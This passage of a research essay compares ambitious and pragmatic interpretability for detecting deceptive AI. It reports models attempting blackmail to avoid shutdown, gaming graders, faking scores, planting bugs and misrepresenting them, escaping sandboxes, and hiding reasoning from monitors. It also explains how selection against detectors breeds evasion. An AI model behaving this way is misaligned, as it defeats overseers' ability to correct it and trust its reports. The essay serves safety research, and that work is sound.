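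Nanda, who uses this audit to argue for pragmatic interpretability, credits the comparison of two prompts, but the SAE deserves some credit too. In longer, automated tests, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature led to several kinds of bad behaviour, as did suppressing at least one other direction. With that feature suppressed, a model in charge of a mine kept maximising production after learning that the runoff was poisoning villagers.

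Segerie would probably say that developers needed better tests more than better tools. Anthropic partly agrees, since it took the results as strong evidence that it needed more realistic evaluations. Steering gave the company a reason to distrust a perfect score, though it did not make the model safer. An ambitious researcher would most want to know how recognising a test changes the model's decision, and that is still unexplained.

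### Putting activations into words

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues re-examined the model with the hidden motive using their natural language autoencoder, in which a copy of the model describes activations in words. AI agents acted as the investigators, and in one version they had no access to the training data. The researchers trained both the autoencoder and a competing SAE on general text that did not include the Oxford documents.

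Anthropic reports that agents with the new tool discovered the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Agents without it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it and ran the tool on the answer. Some of the descriptions it produced mentioned known biases of reward models. The SAE had features for particular habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive behind them.

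If attempts are independent, 20 attempts with the tool would include at least one success more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with less than half the time without it. In the game, a grader who knows the answer identifies the correct reports. An investigator outside the game would have no such grader, and about 17 of the 20 reports made with the tool would be wrong.

The result also depended on choices that an investigator could easily get wrong. Earlier work on the same model had shown which layer to examine. When the researchers trained the tool on a later layer, its descriptions mentioned particular habits but not reward models. The copy that wrote the descriptions also started as the altered model, so it had already learned about the Oxford paper, and its descriptions could reflect that learning instead of what the activation contained. This setup was fair, since developers would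 do the same in a real audit. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which is reasonable but favors this kind of tool.

The tool helped agents connect an odd habit they had already noticed to its cause, but it did not help them find more of these habits. It raised their success rate even when they could search all the training data, but gave no benefit when they had only the text from the first stage, where ordinary search worked very well. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and says it interprets the results cautiously.

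Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the tool to estimate how often Claude Opus 4.6 silently recognises that it is being tested. They used the tool to describe 50 random positions in each of the model's transcripts, and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. By this measure, the model showed awareness in 16 per cent of cases on a test of destructive coding, although it never said so. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and below 1 per cent in ordinary conversations with users.

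Nobody can check these figures against what the model really believes, so the researchers changed the conditions in ways that should make the model more or less suspicious of being tested. The measure rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote test prompts to look like real requests. These results support using the measure to compare tests. It is a poor guide to the absolute level of awareness, because on a test that tempts the model to blackmail someone, it showed less awareness than the model openly expressed.

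A simpler method would be to ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might also work, but they prefer their tool because a deceptive model could lie and because the question might prompt the model to notice clues it had missed earlier. These reasons are sensible, but they do not show that the tool is more accurate than asking.

The tool does not reveal how a model computes anything, so an ambitious researcher would value it mainly as a source of hypotheses, which is how its developers recommend using it. A pragmatic researcher has more reason to be pleased, because the tool beat its competitors on a task with answers that could be checked. A critic would point out that it still failed at least 85 per cent of the time, even though the model had no skill at evading it.

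### Words the model has not written

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a cheaper instrument. This was the original version of the Jacobian lens, which produces a list of words that an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. Apart from a rescaling step, the lens computes the word scores as

W J a

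Here a is the activation, J is the table of how changes in that layer affect the final layer on average across a thousand texts, and W is the step that normally turns the model's final activations into word scores.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a blackmail scenario. The model, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" as the model read about the affair and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early on.

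The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments connected with tests and fiction. The share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. The model had attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs before the change, and did so in 13 (7 per cent) afterwards. In most of the other runs, it still refused on ethical grounds.

This agrees with the system card's result, although the method and scenario differed. The same company studied the same model, so the evidence is not fully independent, and the 180 attempts came from only six prompts. The 28 items also included "fake" and a fragment of "false". Removing them might make it harder for the model to doubt anything it reads, including the threat to shut it down.

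The lens also gave information about models with planted flaws. In Marks's model, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of answers, even when someone had only asked for 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a version of the model without the hidden motive. An older lens, which does not correct for changes between layers, showed neither word even in the model with the motive. But the researchers knew which words to look for. Most of the other words on the list were ordinary, such as "chat" and "assistant", and an investigator who did not know the answer might have overlooked "bias".

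Another model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Safety training had made it behave well in ordinary conversation, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent. On 40 ordinary programming requests, words such as "secretly" and "fraud" appeared as it began to answer, but they almost never appeared in a comparison model. This looks like a warning that developers want and would not get from the model's behaviour in conversation.

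However, the words already appeared at an earlier stage of training, when the model had read documents about cheating but had not yet practised it. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a sign of a disposition that later training strengthened. Alternatively, the lens may partly detect what a model has read about. A developer would need to know which explanation is right, because under the second, a model might set off an alarm just by having read about cheating.

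Gurnee and colleagues also used their findings to design a training method. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical considerations. They did not ask it to reflect in the later tests. In one test, the model had to summarise the work so far in 27 transcripts where an agent had planted a software bug and claimed to have discovered it. The training lowered the model's average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but did not change the score of the model without this training.

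Most work on partial tools tries to detect bad goals, but this experiment tried to give a model better ones. It also comes close to Gao's idea of knowing why a method works, because the researchers could identify the internal change behind the improvement and undo it. In a second test, with the model instructed to deceive users, training reduced the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing a similar set of words raised it only to 0.23. The same removal also made the untrained model more deceptive, so some of that rise may have come from disrupting the model. Yudkowsky would also ask whether the model now cares about honesty or has only learned to have honest words ready.

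Gurnee and colleagues argue more broadly that the patterns the lens detects form a small shared workspace, which many parts of the network read from and write to. When they deleted its contents, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the model still produced fluent text but lost almost all of its ability to reason in several steps. An ambitious researcher could welcome this as a discovery about how the whole network is organised, although the workspace accounts for less than a tenth of the network's activity. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the workspace.

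### Audits before release and after an incident

Anthropic used these tools in 2026 when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. In most of the published cases, someone had already noticed odd behaviour and wanted to explain it.

| What the model did | What the internal evidence added | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| An early Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian and other languages | It represented the user as a native speaker of the other language long before it answered | Researchers found faulty training data that matched this explanation |
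| Opus 4.6 gave the right answer to a sum, 491, without mentioning that its tool had returned 492 | It had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that | Circuit tracing gave the same account |
| Opus 4.6 edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system | "Manipulation" and "realistic" appeared as it invented the numbers | The transcript showed the edit |
| Mythos Preview used a forbidden shortcut in its code and added a label denying it | Descriptions of its activations mentioned misleading a grader | The code contained both the shortcut and the label |

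The Russian case is the most convincing because it led to evidence that anyone with access to the training data can check without trusting the tool. The descriptions suggested that the model was looking for clues to the user's "real" language. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they then found such examples.

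In the case of the sum, the safety question is whether the model meant to hide the discrepancy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to deception only when the model gave its answer, and concluded that it had noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive. Gurnee and colleagues, describing what seems to be the same kind of case, report that "secret" appeared as soon as the wrong number came back. The system prompt had told the model that users could not see the tool's output, which might explain the word. Findings from both interpretability tools therefore indicate that the model noticed something, but leave its intention uncertain.

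Internal evidence can add little when the behaviour is already plain, as with the score file. Developers would object to the invented numbers whatever words appeared in the lens, and Anthropic says only that "realistic" likely reflects an intention to make the data look plausible. The tool added more with Mythos Preview, because the model had written nothing about a grader and the false label might otherwise have looked like a careless mistake.

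Lindsey's team wants to answer the same kind of question after real security incidents. The closest published case is an internal coding session in which Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to plant one. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed its plan, and "fake" before any similar word appeared in the model's own text. This helps show when the model made the decision, though the transcript was enough to reveal the deception. The outside investigators' reports on the break-in at Hugging Face contain no such evidence from model internals.

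The computation required is one obstacle to using the more expressive tool, the natural language autoencoder, on such incidents. It generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so covering a transcript of 100,000 tokens would mean generating 50 million. Its developers consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The Jacobian lens needs only a small calculation at each layer and could cover the whole transcript, but its lists of single words do not show how the ideas fit together. For example, "fake" could refer to the model's own plan or to something it has just read.

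### What outsiders have been able to check

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models. The company has access that outsiders lack, and it chose which cases to publish. It also reports results that weaken its claims, including one that others may not be able to reproduce. In that experiment, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when a user asked for odd ones, because the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the tool's description, and steering the model to match, made odd answers more common. But the original behaviour depended on small technical details and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

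Anthropic has released code for both tools so that others can try them on open models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example with the Jacobian lens on one of these models, which shows that the method runs elsewhere but does not test it on a safety problem. An independent researcher, Chalnev, developed a method very similar to natural language autoencoders at about the same time. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects invited experts' responses to the work on the shared workspace, including those of Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists whose theory of the brain inspired that work. Expert comments can improve the interpretation of a result, but they cannot replace repeating the experiment.

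The most useful outside test would involve a model whose behaviour when nobody is testing it is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project along these lines at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The project has produced several models that act differently during evaluations. Researchers can compare how such a model behaves under steering with how it behaves when it believes it is in real use. Anthropic could not make that comparison for Sonnet 4.5, so nobody knows how close 8 per cent was to the true figure.

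## Whether the tools would work on more capable AI

Anthropic could get only a rough idea of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would behave outside a test, and a more capable AI might try to fool its testers.

Many people hope that such an AI would find it much harder to fake its thoughts than its words. Neel Nanda used to believe that this made interpretability the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that people who make this argument hold black-box methods to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. By high reliability he means something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubts that any current line of research will achieve that for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

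### Problems that nobody can count

Nanda sees the lack of ground truth as the main difficulty. Nobody has a complete list of what is going on inside a large model, so researchers can count the problems a tool finds but not the ones it misses.

Ecologists face a similar difficulty when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and check how many of the next catch carry marks. The same method can be applied to AI tools. Suppose one tool finds 20 problems in a model and another finds 15, including 12 of the same ones. The second tool found 60 per cent of the first tool's problems. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 15 problems are 60 per cent of the total, so the total is 25. Together the tools found 23, so they missed two.

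But the answer would be the same even if the model had another hundred problems that neither tool could detect. A model that hides its intentions well would have such problems.

Nanda therefore thinks interpretability is better at showing that a model is deceptive than at showing that it isn't. To rule deception out, researchers would have to know whether they need to understand 90 per cent, 99 per cent or 99.99 per cent of the model. He guesses that deception would sit in the part of a network that researchers can understand rather than in its long tail of messy rules, but he can't be sure. A commenter with experience in neuroscience wrote that much the same problems hold back that field, and that easy access to a network's internals does not remove them. Eric Ho of Goodfire had cited that access as a reason for optimism.

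When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they know what an audit should find, but planted flaws may differ from flaws that arise by accident. Another commenter pointed out that AI companies put much more work into a chatbot's friendly manner than researchers put into a test model's. Asking a test model about its hidden goals, or starting its reply with the first words of a confession, may work only because nobody trained it thoroughly to sound harmless. In real models, internals might therefore be more trustworthy relative to outputs than auditing games suggest.

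Planted flaws could also be unusually easy to detect in a model's internals. The Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" in the model that Marks and colleagues trained to flatter its graders, but that model had learned its motive from documents written to teach it. A motive that developed gradually during ordinary training might leave a weaker trace, or one that nobody would recognise.

Developers already have to make this kind of inference. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the company's newer models, based on experience with its earlier ones. The report draws the weaker conclusion that this is "somewhat unlikely" from training processes that Anthropic designed to be adversarial. One limitation it lists is that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

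Nanda still wants internal methods as one layer of defence among several. Probes need so little compute that developers can run them all the time and use the results to decide when to run a more demanding method. If a probe flags 1 per cent of a million conversations, for example, a second model can examine only those 10,000 closely.

He also distinguishes superintelligence from the systems that may come before it, which could be dangerous but should be much easier to check. He thinks helping with these earlier systems would justify the investment even if interpretability did nothing for superintelligence. They might also do safety research, and he says he cannot predict what "thousands of years of mech interp geniuses in a data center" would discover.

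### Answers to Nanda

One commenter suggested running only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9 per cent of it, leaving out the remaining 0.1 per cent would also remove any deception hidden there.

This would be a very good safeguard if it worked, but it resembles the strict tests on which every existing technique scores zero, according to Leo Gao. Someone else in the thread doubted that any explanation so far captures more than 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model it addresses. Another objection was that the "understood" part might not be safe, because a feature may not mean quite what researchers think, and parts that each make sense may do something unexpected together.

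A more modest proposal was to watch the trend in deception. Its author expects a capable model with nearly the right goals either to pretend to improve while passing its existing goals to its successors, or to help developers make each successor better. Developers would then need to know only whether deception is high and rising or low and falling, which doesn't require a complete list of anything.

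A trend is easier to measure than an absolute level, but only if the tool works equally well on each generation of models. Suppose 2 per cent of one model's answers are deceptive and the tool catches 80 per cent of them, while 4 per cent of the next model's answers are deceptive and the tool catches 30 per cent. The measured rate falls from 1.6 to 1.2 per cent, and developers conclude that deception is becoming less common.

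One commenter could beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, if it started without its queen, and suggested that safeguards might handicap a superintelligence in the same way. Nanda replied that Stockfish was built for ordinary chess, whereas a superintelligence would know that interpretability exists and could plan around it. The commenter guessed that people would reliably beat even an engine trained to play without its queen.

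One such engine is LeelaQueenOdds. Another commenter reported that it plays at a rating of 2000 to 2700, depending on the time limit, which ranges from a strong club player to a leading grandmaster. The handicap still weakens the engine a great deal, but an ordinary player can no longer reliably beat it.

### What happens when developers act on a detector

Developers could give a model this kind of practice without meaning to. Suppose a fifth of the models a company might train are deceptive, and its detector catches 90 per cent of those and never flags an honest one. If the company discards every flagged model, the deceptive share falls from 20 per cent to 2.4 per cent. But the deceptive models that remain are all ones the detector misses, so running it again would not catch them.

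The company might not notice that the detector had lost its value, because it would still score 90 per cent on planted flaws, which nobody had selected for escaping it. A team that keeps the training methods whose models pass and drops the others causes the same problem, though more slowly than by discarding individual models. Putting the detector's score into the loss function causes it faster.

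A commenter under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* used this worry to argue for deep understanding. In the commenter's view, many pragmatic methods depend on finding a warning signal and then optimising against it, which limits their usefulness because it rewards models for hiding what the signal detects. The commenter argued that developers can delay reaching this limit by acting on the signal sparingly, but can't remove it.

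The commenter gave two reasons why deep understanding should have more potential than shallow methods. Researchers who know what is going wrong can correct the cause instead of suppressing the signal, and a full account of a network may be harder to evade even when developers optimise against it equally hard. Someone replied that this understated the problems with shallow methods, since an AI might encrypt its thoughts and leave nothing to oversee. Such an AI would also be a problem for deep understanding.

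Some indirect evidence supports the claim about shallow methods. People could still fool Redwood Research's injury classifier after its developers repeatedly trained it on its known mistakes. But the classifier had no motive to hide anything, so the experiment does not show how quickly a capable model would learn to evade a probe.

There is less evidence that interpretability could eventually do more. Gao's team used a circuit in a tiny model to predict when the model would close too few brackets, so understanding a mechanism can reveal where it will fail. But nobody was optimising that model to mislead the researchers. Nobody has a full account of how a large model works, so we can't test how reliable such an account would be.

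Developers can sometimes fix the cause of a problem with much less than full understanding. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gave answers in Russian, natural language autoencoders helped Anthropic trace them to faulty training examples, even though these tools do not explain how a network computes anything. The ceiling argument therefore gives developers a good reason to investigate a warning before training it away, but a weaker reason to wait for a complete explanation.

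### Models that write down less

Reading a model's written reasoning was the simple method that worked best for Nanda's team, but it became less dependable in 2026. The method can work because a language model passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much work it can do before it has to write something down. Nanda expected models to need written steps for tasks at the limit of their abilities. As models can do more within their layers, they need written steps for fewer tasks.

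Lindsey reports this change in Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic found to be much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This leaves a monitor less to read, even if the model is not hiding anything.

OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, are partly about something else, namely how well a model can control what it writes. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, OpenAI gave its models more than 13,000 tasks with instructions to alter their reasoning in some way. On reasoning of roughly a thousand tokens, the models followed the instructions at very different rates:

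| Model | Share of cases in which it altered its reasoning as instructed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1 per cent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9 per cent |

A model that can follow such an instruction could also keep a plan out of its reasoning, though following the instruction is not itself deception. In some tests, Astra wrote less when OpenAI told it that someone was monitoring its reasoning. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning, only commands to other software. OpenAI's safety document, quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026), describes a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model.

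Monitoring a model's reasoning still has some value. Greg Bensinger of Reuters writes in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (2026) that Astra could not yet consistently obscure its reasoning on harder problems, where Nanda expected models to need that reasoning. But in November OpenAI reported that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz expects that such monitoring has little value where it matters most, or soon will have little. He accepts that monitors can for now catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they have access to both the reasoning and the actions.

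Much of the earlier safety work depended on readable reasoning. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI reported that training its o3 model to reason about rules against scheming had cut its rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 per cent. The company noted that these results relied on being able to read and trust the model's reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, said it would have been much harder without the agents' written reasoning.

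The newest models do better on many safety tests. Astra set off about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, down from 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that it was being tested. These scores may reflect real improvement, but developers now have less reason to trust them.

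Lindsey sees a need now for monitors that read activations, because models' reasoning is becoming less readable. OpenAI is also looking into monitoring activations. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including sandboxes and monitors, so that a failure in one need not be disastrous.

Gao warned in 2025 that many pragmatic approaches would break at some point, and less than a year later one of the most useful was becoming less reliable. Someone who shares Gao's goals can instead conclude that a field that replaces each broken method with another shallow one may run out of replacements just as models become most dangerous.

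Both conclusions are reasonable, but neither follows from the findings alone. The method that became less effective works by reading outputs, and Nanda had called it fragile even while recommending it. Its decline does not show whether probes will fail too. They may still work, since a model has to represent its plans somewhere to act on them, but the need for a monitor is no evidence that anyone can build a good one. Timing also matters for Gao's approach. A method that works for two years can be more useful than a better one that takes ten years to develop, provided that something else is ready when the first fails.

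### What has carried over between models

A probe fitted to one model usually won't work on another, because each network arranges its activations differently. Researchers have to fit it again. The procedure can carry over, and so can a finding about how models work.

| Method or finding | Earlier or smaller model | Later or different model |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | Gave informative words in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Also used on Claude Opus 4.6; an improved version runs on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B |
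| Descriptions of single neurons | One main meaning for about 70 per cent of a sample from GPT-2 XL | One main job for about 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features | Seemed clear in a model with 512 neurons | Often vaguer in large models, and usually worse than probes at detection |
| Cure for shutdown resistance | A clearer instruction always worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro | The same clarification sometimes failed on OpenAI's Codex models |

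The Jacobian lens has transferred well between models so far. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released their improved version with a public demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, a model from a different company. The lens may be easy to transfer because it requires little more than layers and a final step that produces words. But showing sensible words on a new model is a much easier test than catching deception there.

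Nick Cammarata's results are the most encouraging about scale. He found that larger image networks learned narrower concepts, and *I Can See Everything* quotes his claim that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, individual neurons in larger models may be easier to understand. His percentages for language models are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because he counted neurons in one model and poles in the other. The audits he and his colleagues at Goodfire have published cover models with far fewer than trillions of parameters.

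Results from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a reason to be cautious about extrapolating from small models. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes a feature that seemed to represent "God". On closer inspection, a feature like this might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection at all. Different teams also reported different maps of the same model. Researchers found these problems by closer study of models that weren't hiding anything.

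In his interview with Nanda, Wiblin raised the further problem that deception might look different in a new model. There may be many ways to deceive people, and researchers would know only the ones they had seen. Refitting a probe doesn't help if the examples used to fit it show a different kind of deception from the new model's.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an internal measure that Anthropic has applied to several recent models. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews transcripts of each model's tests, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tools linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a particular choice it made. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent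 for Mythos 5.2.

This is the kind of trend that Nanda's commenter hoped to watch, but it is hard to interpret. Suspicions may affect more of the newest model's choices, or the tools may work better on it. Cheema complains that Anthropic also says little about whether those suspicions made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, developers know that the tests are less informative but not how much to adjust the results.

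A change of architecture could be harder to cope with than a change of size. When Astra came out, there were reports that it used "recurrent depth". TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra* explains that this lets a model consider a problem several times before it acts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the original report confused but did not give details. He also promised that OpenAI would hold back from scaling up its models if its ability to monitor their alignment fell below a certain level.

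If future models reason in loops without writing anything, researchers could still read their activations and fit probes to them. Tracing a circuit would be harder, because the same layer might do different work on each pass. Commenters under Nanda's essay call this unwritten reasoning "neuralese". One of them, who works on ways to contain AI systems that may be hostile, already assumes written reasoning will not be available. Another expects neuralese to be somewhat interpretable and suggests developers could push models to use only kinds they can inspect. A third suspects that moving from words to neuralese would weaken oversight less than training a model against the people reading its reasoning.

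## How time, incentives and money shape the choice

A method helps only if it is ready before the AI that makes it necessary. Two researchers who agree on every result so far could therefore still choose different work if they disagree about how much time they have.

### How much the deadline matters

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one team needs eight years to work out how large networks compute, and then has a 20 per cent chance of halving the risk of an AI catastrophe. Another team needs only a year to build a detector, with an 80 per cent chance of cutting the risk by 5 per cent. Each new generation of models breaks the detector, so the team has to keep rebuilding it, and only the latest version counts. On average, the two projects cut the risk by these amounts:

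| Project | If very capable AI arrives in 4 years | If it arrives in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Understand networks | 0 | 10 per cent |
| Build and rebuild a detector | 4 per cent | 4 per cent |

If p is the probability of the later date, the project to understand networks is worth 10p per cent on average, and the detector is worth 4 per cent whatever p is. The two are equal when p is 0.4. A researcher who gives the later date a 50 per cent chance should therefore try to understand networks, while a colleague who agrees about everything else but gives it a 30 per cent chance should build the detector.

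The result also depends on the assumption that detectors become less effective over time. If each year's gain lasted, the second team would cut the risk by nearly 40 per cent in twelve years and would do better under either deadline. The long project, however, risks less than it appears to if the team can tell early that it is failing, as Christiano thinks ARC might within a year.

Forecasts of the real deadline moved earlier in 2026. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 30 per cent chance that an AI system could train a more powerful successor with no human involved by 2027, and about a 60 per cent chance by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). Someone who accepted these odds and expected very capable AI to follow soon after would put the chance of the later date in the example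 at 40 per cent at most.

METR later studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that abilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation could put fully self-improving AI less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that something could slow progress. METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks matters most for such an extrapolation, but Anthropic redacted it, so outsiders cannot check it.

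The disagreement is about more than deadlines. The commenter who sided with Gao argued that very capable AI could plausibly be more than a few years away, but guessed that most people on the other side doubt that current ambitious research is promising. Someone with that doubt would lower the 20 per cent in the example, and might then prefer the detector even with twelve years available.

Companies can also move the deadline. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next leading model from November to January, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026). Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks would help the detector team but is less than 2 per cent of an eight-year project. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to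 alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Lindsey announced his team's new priorities three days after Amodei's announcement.

### If AI systems do the research

AI could also shorten the eight-year project. Suppose that after two years AI systems triple the team's speed. The team then does the remaining six years' work in two years and finishes just as the earlier deadline arrives. But AI systems may also speed up AI development. If they triple that too, the last two years before the deadline shrink to eight months, in which the team does two years' work. The project is then half done when very capable AI arrives, as it would have been without any help. Automation therefore lets the long project finish in time only if it speeds up interpretability more than it speeds up AI development.

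The best measurements so far are of AI development. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's model research and development, up from none in February. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. The figure is Anthropic's own and does not separate out interpretability.

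Some evidence comes from safety research. The Decoder describes an Anthropic trial in which AI agents did better than the company's baselines on a small alignment problem. In interpretability, the clearest examples are the agents that ran experiments on single neurons for Tigges and colleagues and the agents that investigated an Anthropic model with a hidden motive. The first group described neurons well, though on an easy test, while the second usually failed to find the motive without access to the training data.

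The difference is likely due in part to how easy it is to check a neuron's description. An agent can repeatedly write new text, see whether the neuron fires and revise the description. It has no such test for a suspected hidden motive. Clark describes most AI research as unglamorous engineering, such as debugging and adjusting settings, and thinks models already do this well, but that the ideas that changed the field have still come from people. Labelling neurons resembles this engineering, but if neurons turn out to be the wrong units to study, finding better ones may take a new idea.

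Still, cheap labour of this kind could make some ambitious work possible. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million neuron poles. Nobody would pay people to describe them all, because at ten minutes each it would take about 300 working years.

People disagree about what to do until AI can automate interpretability research. A pragmatic researcher can leave deep understanding to future AI systems and build tools now to check their work. A supporter of Gao's view thinks ambitious work now could prepare for that automation. Strict tests and fully explained small networks would help, since AI agents make faster progress when they can check their results.

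The tools for checking matter because errors can build up when each AI helps to train the next. Clark calculates that an alignment method that is 99.9 per cent accurate would fall to about 95 per cent after 50 generations and about 60 per cent after 500 if nobody corrected the errors along the way. Catching such errors is one of the main proposed uses of interpretability, but if the same AI systems also run the checks, whatever caused an error may also keep them from noticing it.

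### The streetlight charge

John Wentworth, who proposed retargeting the search, doubts that most safety researchers choose their work by asking what would help in time. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he argues that most of them work on easy problems rather than on those that could decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to the drunk man in an old joke who drops his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

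Wentworth's main explanation does not require anyone to be lazy or dishonest. He imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, learns why this is so hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves into governance. Bob works on debate between AIs and gets some modest results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. They can see his progress, but they can hardly measure whether it helps humanity survive. Over time, the field fills with people like Bob. Wentworth grants that the easy problems could also be the right ones, since the same selection would happen either way.

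Wentworth thinks something similar happens inside companies. He imagines the head of an AI company, whom he calls Sam, choosing between a safety thinker whose views rule out a race to AGI and one whose views can be read loosely as allowing one. Sam adopts the second thinker's views. Either kind of interpretability would also be acceptable to Sam, because a company can fund it and keep building AI.

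Wentworth also thinks that individual researchers flinch from hard problems and justify it afterwards, for example by saying that they are making useful marginal progress, or that their work will help with near-term AI, which will then help with the rest. Nanda gives almost exactly these reasons for pragmatic interpretability. The reasons may still be right. Someone who had weighed the options carefully could give the same ones as someone who had flinched, and Wentworth's account offers no way to distinguish the two.

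Researchers pursuing ambitious interpretability can also be accused of studying what is easy rather than what matters most. They often study tiny networks because they can hope to explain them completely. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* proposed a research lab that would fully explain models with one layer, then two, then four. Supporters of the proposal could answer that this work builds towards explaining larger models, but that is true only if what they learn from four layers helps with a hundred.

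Two later reviewers of Wentworth's essay disagreed about it. One argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a correct decision to work where progress is possible. If one problem is five times as important as another but researchers are a hundred times less likely to solve it, they do more good by working on the less important one. The reviewer also wrote that Wentworth got some checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of the researchers at MATS. The review cites a reply by Gao, who pointed out that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway.

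The other reviewer found the essay insightful, especially about the flinching, but disliked its picture of a field organised around solving one problem. This reviewer argued that people with well-developed curiosity and taste can do great alignment work without aiming directly at a solution.

The man in the streetlight joke is foolish because he knows that his keys are in the park. Safety researchers do not know where the solution is, so it makes sense for them to start where they can see. Wentworth believes he knows roughly where the hard problems are, but he sets out to explain why streetlighting happens and refers readers elsewhere for proof that it does. His essay is therefore a plausible account of how a field could go wrong, but weak evidence that interpretability has. Nanda's team takes a reasonable precaution against streetlighting by asking of each proxy task whether success would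 really change anyone's mind about the larger goal.

Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physicist a few years past a PhD, who he says quickly see ways to approach the hard problems, and letting them form a mostly separate community. He blames the field's current state largely on recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which attract ordinary science and engineering undergraduates.

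### What earns credit

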